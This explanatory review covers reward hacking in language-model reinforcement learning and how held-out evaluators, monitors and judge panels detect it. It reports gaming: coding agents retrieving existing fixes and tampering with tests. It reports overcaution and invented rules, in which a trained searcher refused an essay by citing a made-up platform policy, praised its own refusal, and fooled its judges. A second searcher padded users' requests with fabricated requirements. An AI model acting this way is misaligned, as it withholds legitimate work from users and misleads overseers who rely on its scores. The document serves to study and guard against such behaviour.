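A tool can add information that the votes lack. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers and gives verified ones more weight. Suppose there are 100 answers in the original proportions, and a tool confirms 20 of the 40 correct answers and 5 of the 45 that share the leading error. If a confirmed answer counts as three votes, the correct answer wins by 80 votes to 55. The tool can make some errors, but they must differ from the model's. If the model misreads the problem and writes a program based on that misreading, the program will confirm the wrong answer.

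Training on other tasks first may also help, by increasing the number of problems on which the correct answer gets the most votes. *Learning on the Job* (2025) selects tasks related to the target problems from an outside collection. With Qwen3-8B, training on these tasks beat majority-vote training on most benchmarks. Training on them first and then on the target problems with majority votes gave the best results on every mathematics benchmark.

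A small number of true labels should correct errors shared across many problems better than errors specific to one. If a model answers 0 to everything, even a few labelled problems will penalize that answer, and the correction can extend to unlabelled problems because the model uses the same weights for all of them. A wrong answer that is popular on only one problem may go uncorrected unless that problem is labelled. Partial labelling worked well in Moya and colleagues' digit task, but the errors in that task were much more uniform than those in ordinary mathematics.

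DeepSeekMath-V2's automatic labels have a weakness similar to that of majority votes, since repeated reports can all miss the same error. However, its judge started from expert labels.

### Does every fixed reward stop working?

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team argues that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". The paper studies coding agents, which edit software and run commands over many steps. The team reasons that any test or judge captures only part of what a user wants, and that a stronger agent will find more ways to pass the test without satisfying the user. Developers must therefore keep improving the checker along with the agent.

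The team's main experiment used software bugs with automated tests. Before training, the developers removed later fixes from the project histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. Agents still retrieved existing solutions in 4.32% of attempts, and 72.3% of those passed the tests, compared with 60.0% of all attempts. Attempts that involved tampering with the tests passed only 47.3% of the time.

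The team then added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and penalizes suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the original fix. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer examined recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the developers added recurring ones to the monitor's list of behaviours to penalize.

| Average over three versions of SWE-bench | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
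|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without triggering the monitor | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests but triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight points, so a developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the agent that cheated more. This result is strong evidence for monitoring how an agent obtains its result. It doesn't show that the monitor had to keep changing, because the experiment has no run with a frozen monitor. The same monitor also decided which passes counted as clean, so passes obtained through a shortcut it had never learned to recognize would have raised the score.

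In another experiment in the paper, results improved because the judge could see how web pages behaved, not because it was retrained as the searcher improved. When judges scored pages from code and screenshots, the searcher learned to write longer and longer code. With a judge that clicked through each page in a browser, test results were better and code length stayed stable.

Revising a judge can make it worse. The team repeatedly rewrote the instructions for a judge of whole software projects and measured how often the judge picked the best of up to four versions. Accuracy reached 67.4% with the fourth set of instructions, then fell to 59.6% with a fifth, more detailed set. The paper leaves training the judge and the searcher together to future work.

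The theoretical support is also weaker than the claim. The paper cites Skalse and colleagues to argue that hacking is inevitable, but their theorem doesn't show what happens in a real training run. It also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide every question about what other programs do. A checker can avoid that problem by requiring the searcher to supply a proof and rejecting any program whose proof it can't confirm.

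*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained models with a fixed checker of this kind. Training reward and the share of held-out programs that passed verification rose together throughout the reported runs. On one task, that share grew from 3.1% to 68.8% and was still rising when training ended. The same kind of checker determined both the reward and the share, so they can't show any gap between the formal specification and what a user wanted. Such gaps do occur, and Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of formal-proof benchmarks that found statements so empty that proving them meant nothing.

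A fixed reward can remain useful for a long time if the searcher can't exploit it and the specification covers what matters. But GRPO gives no training signal on a problem once every attempt passes. The searcher then needs harder problems, and retraining an accurate checker on the old ones won't help.

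## Testing the pipeline with evaluators outside the training loop

A developer can't tell from the pipeline's own score whether the searcher has gamed the checker, because real improvement and errors that the checker accepts can produce identical verdicts, as Moya and colleagues showed. This is true whether the developer freezes the checker or keeps retraining it. To tell the two apart, the developer needs a held-out evaluator, which is a judge, panel or answer key that measures results and never supplies a reward.

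### Scoring the same outputs twice

The basic test uses a fixed set of tasks that the searcher doesn't train on. At regular points during training, the searcher answers them, and the training judge and the held-out evaluator both score the same answers. The developer tracks the gap between the two scores.

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, propose reporting how much of the gain a held-out panel confirms:

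$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{training}}}$$

Each Δ is the score at the last checkpoint minus the score at the first. If the training judge's score rises from 50% to 80% and the panel's rises from 45% to 51%, the ratio is 0.2, meaning the panel's score rose a fifth as much as the training judge's. A negative ratio means the panel's score fell while the training judge's rose.

A comparison of the first and last checkpoints can miss a decline between them, so Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) ran the test every 20 training steps. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring each answer against a rubric (a list of criteria written for that question). Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much to run as GPT-4o-mini, was the held-out judge on a separate set of medical questions. The held-out score peaked at 31.2% around step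 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a second experiment on science questions, the held-out score fell 22 points from its peak.

The size of the gap between the two judges' scores means little by itself, because a strict evaluator may score every answer 20 points lower than the training judge does, even before training starts. A constant difference like this can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise, so Yang and colleagues treat only that divergence as a sign of hacking. They acknowledge that the held-out judge's own errors could change as the searcher's style changes. To check for this, they also looked at which criteria the training judge overrated and how the answers had changed, and both pointed to template-like shortcuts.

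Their proposed remedy was to remove a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at every step, so that no single criterion was a permanent target. Late in the science runs, the average training reward was 94.8% with the full rubric and 95.7% with about half the criteria removed. The held-out scores were 50.4% and 57.4%, respectively. A developer who had only the training rewards would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

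### How often is new credit undeserved?

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examines the gap one criterion at a time. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medical and science questions, with rewards from either a weak or a strong judge in each subject. They chose the judges by comparing them with the majority vote of three models from different families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which then served as the held-out panel. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on about 92% in both subjects.

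Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. Let N be 1 if the judge credits a criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. Let J be 1 if all three panel members reject that credit, and 0 otherwise. If w is the criterion's weight in the rubric, the exploitation rate is

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

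where the sums cover every criterion for every test question. Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. The whole panel rejects the first, two members reject the second, and nobody rejects the third. The rate is 5/10, or 50%, because the second rejection wasn't unanimous.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
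| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Searchers with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same increase in exploitation on medical questions, so the problem wasn't confined to a small model. With the strong judge, the training reward and the panel's score stayed close together, but the panel still rejected a steady share of the new credit the judge gave.

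The formula counts only new credit, and it counts a criterion again each time the answer loses credit for it and regains it, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of all the judge's credit was false. Once a searcher stops improving, it earns little new credit that it deserves, so the rate can stay high even if the searcher finds no new ways to fool the judge.

Results on an outside benchmark suggest that training with the weak judge hurt the searcher's performance. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the searcher trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The searcher trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed near that level. Comparing scores only before and after training would have shown an improvement for both searchers and missed the decline. GPT-4.1 did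 the grading, so these results still depend on a model's judgment.

The researchers call the exploitation rate a lower bound because it requires a unanimous rejection, but it is one only if unanimous rejections are nearly always right. They compared the models' pass-or-fail judgments with about 3,200 expert labels each in medicine and science. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong training judge scored about 80, and the weak one scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. By this measure, the strong judge was about as good as the panel members checking it. The experts had graded answers by older GPT-4 models, so their labels don't show how accurate the panel was on answers that training had shaped.

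The weak training judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistakes occurred in nearly the same proportions. A model classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a requirement, such as naming one of two required drugs. In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied, and in 29%, it accepted a related but different claim.

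### When every evaluator reads the same rubric

The panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so it couldn't detect a fault in them. To look for one, the researchers had the three panel models compare the original model and the medical searcher trained with the strong judge, both with and without the rubric. The panel chose the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

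On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so longer answers had more chances to earn points. The judges in the comparison without rubrics were instructed to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors, which may have widened the difference. Even so, a held-out judge that takes its criteria from the training reward can miss the same faults that the reward misses.

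### A trick that also fools the held-out judge

Liu and colleagues found a more serious failure of the two-scorer test. Their held-out judge was gpt-oss-120b, whose scores they had also used as labels for training smaller judges. They trained some of these smaller judges to score immediately and others to reason first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning before training on its scores. They then trained several searchers against each kind of judge.

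The test worked with the judges that didn't reason. The searchers eventually earned close to the maximum reward of 9, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Using larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Giving a judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b didn't prevent it either.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores rose. The scores from gpt-oss-120b improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which would normally suggest that the searchers had improved. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that a searcher based on Llama-3.1-8B had refused to write a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, claiming that platform policy didn't allow essays. It added a marker suggesting that the response had ended, praised its own refusal, and invented a policy banning what the user had requested. gpt-oss-120b judged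 that the refusal was correct and deserved a 9. The searcher used this strategy consistently in more than 100 answers that the researchers read.

Changing the judge's instructions didn't help, even when the researchers added rules against this trick. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The searcher scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another searcher, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3. This second searcher added made-up requirements to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as real.

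One possible explanation is that the small judges learned gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained only on scores agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as closely as one that had also imitated its reasoning (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But searchers trained against the scores-only judge fooled that judge without earning high scores from gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that learning the reasoning makes a better judge. It may also have made the judge easier to fool in the same ways as gpt-oss-120b, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Imitation can't explain the Arena-Hard result, because GPT-4.1 wasn't used to train the judges. Both evaluators that were fooled are models from 2025, so newer ones may be harder to fool this way.

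The effect of shared weaknesses on the test is easy to calculate. Suppose a share h of the searcher's answers are hacks that the training judge always accepts, the held-out evaluator accepts a hack with probability c, and both are right about everything else. The gap between their scores is then

$$\text{gap} = h\,(1 - c)$$

If 40% of the answers are hacks and the evaluator accepts 10% of them, the gap is 36 points. If it accepts 90% of them, the gap is only 4 points, even though hacks are just as frequent. A growing gap is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but a small gap is reassuring only if the evaluator would probably have rejected the hacks.

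*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls its oracle judge independent of the training reward because the researchers used it only for evaluation. This stops the searcher from training directly against the oracle, but the oracle may still make the same mistakes as the judge that supplied the reward.

### How many opinions does a panel provide?

Adding judges from other companies helps less than the number of judges suggests. If n judges make errors with an average pairwise correlation of ρ, a standard estimate of how many independent judges they are worth is

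$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. An answer counted as an error if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, and people often disagree about these questions, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

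More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with known preferences. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The errors of frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

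Smaller open models made different mistakes from frontier models, with a correlation of only about 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open one. Adding five open judges to six frontier ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three best frontier judges. A developer looking for hacks can avoid this trade-off by tracking each judge's score separately. A falling score from a weak judge may reveal a problem that a majority vote would hide.

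Both studies used ordinary responses, which no searcher had optimized against a judge. The results show that shared errors are common, but they are not enough to predict how many panel members a trained searcher will fool.

### What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator is most useful when its errors have a different cause from the training judge's. The main options differ in cost and in which errors they miss.

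| Evaluator | Why its errors may differ | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from another model family | Different developer and training | Moderate, and high for a panel of frontier models | Tricks that work on many language models |
| Experts who grade a sample | They don't rely on a model's verdict | High for each answer | Rare hacks outside the sample and errors that look convincing |
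| Answer key kept out of training | Someone fixed the answers in advance | Low for each answer once the key exists | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, and mistakes in the key |
| Program that runs the output | It tests what the output does | Building and securing the tests | Behaviour that the tests don't cover |

Experts don't need to grade many answers to find a common hack. If a tenth of the answers the judge accepts are hacks, a random sample of 30 will include at least one 96% of the time, but the chance falls to 26% if only one in a hundred is a hack. A person would have needed to read only one answer from Liu and colleagues' searcher to notice that it had refused to write an essay.

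Estimating a small change in quality takes far more labels, and a model judge can replace only some of them. Kohli cites a proof that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half. If experts would need to grade 1,000 answers without the judge, they would still need to grade at least 500 with it. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find which mistakes model judges share before relying on their agreement.

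An answer key works only if the searcher can't read it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that improve themselves in a loop. Runs that exploited a readable answer key had reported scores of 100% on all six test suites, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

An evaluator may also need to see how the searcher produced its result. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and uses two model judges to find the agents that take them. In one task, the judges agreed on 41 cases of hacking, and in every case the evidence came from the record of the agent's work and was not directly visible in its code. An evaluator that read only the submitted code could have missed all of them. The researchers added a third model as a further check but didn't treat it as ground truth.

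### Accuracy before training and accuracy after it

Developers often validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a fixed set of outputs. Wan and colleagues argue that this overstates the judge's value as a training reward, because training can make a rare error common if the judge scores it highly. The same error does much less harm when a developer uses the judge to sort existing data, because those outputs were not optimized for the judge's score.

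A verifier's accuracy can change with the kind of input even without training. Wan and colleagues describe a robot verifier that researchers tested on recorded video and on model-generated video of the same tasks. Its accuracy differed by eight points between the two, which the researchers attributed to flaws in the generated video.

The survey found no measurement in robotics of how agreement with people diverges from the benefit to a trained robot, so the argument relies on the mechanism and on evidence from language models. For example, Huang and colleagues found that checkers' accuracy on a fixed set didn't predict which ones would resist hacking. Wan and colleagues recommend having people label outputs from the first and last checkpoints, then reporting the judge's error rate on each. Kenton and colleagues tracked their judge similarly in the debate study, using its Matthews correlation.

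### Choosing checkpoints with the held-out score

A developer can use a held-out score to decide when to stop training, but keeping the checkpoint with the highest score also selects for evaluator errors that raise the score. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and the evaluator's score for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. The developer should therefore measure the chosen checkpoint again on new tasks.

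Systematic errors are worse because new tasks don't remove them. A developer who used gpt-oss-120b to choose among Liu and colleagues' checkpoints would have favoured the late ones, which had learned to refuse requests and invent policies. The developer would have selected the model that best exploited the evaluator, even though the searcher would never have been trained on the held-out score.

Using an outside evaluator once to choose a model does limited harm to its reliability. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* illustrates this with an analogy about finding a French speaker. If you ask people to translate a phrase without warning, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If you put up a poster offering £1,000,000 for the translation, the first passer-by can get it from ChatGPT. Selecting a model with a test resembles asking without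 warning, while training a model to pass the test resembles putting up the poster. Selection still works poorly if good candidates are rare. If 1% of candidates are trustworthy and they are only twice as likely to pass as the rest, a candidate that passes has about a 2% chance of being trustworthy.

The difference between selection and training shrinks when the developer keeps using the same evaluator. Picking one of 20 checkpoints reveals at most log₂ 20, or 4.3, bits of information about how the evaluator scores. Doing this for 50 training runs can reveal up to 216 bits, especially if the developer uses each result to choose the next reward, prompt or data set. After enough rounds, the whole process optimizes the held-out score, but more slowly than training would. *BAITBENCH* found a related pattern in individual agents. Those that took shortcuts tended to have kept more experiments that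 improved the visible score, but this correlation doesn't show that keeping those experiments caused the hacking.

Expert labels can leak in the same way when a developer uses them to adjust a judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers tuned a judge's instructions on 15 directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full suite of 54 software repositories, agreement fell to 51.9%.

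To limit leakage, a developer can use one evaluator to choose checkpoints and reserve another, with different tasks, for a final measurement. If the developer changes the training because of the final result, the reserved evaluator has also become part of the selection process and will eventually need replacing. The drawback of keeping an evaluator in reserve is that it can't be used to improve the searcher. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post with the French-speaker analogy, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others in reserve.

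*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to choose a stopping point without using the panel. The method samples the searcher's answers when it has the rubric, then measures how much less probable the same answers are when it doesn't. This difference shrinks as the searcher learns to meet the rubric unaided. In medical runs with the weak judge, choosing the checkpoint where the difference was smallest lost at most 0.13% of the panel's peak score, while choosing it by the training judge's score lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The method can't detect a fault in the rubric, but it keeps the panel unused until the final measurement.
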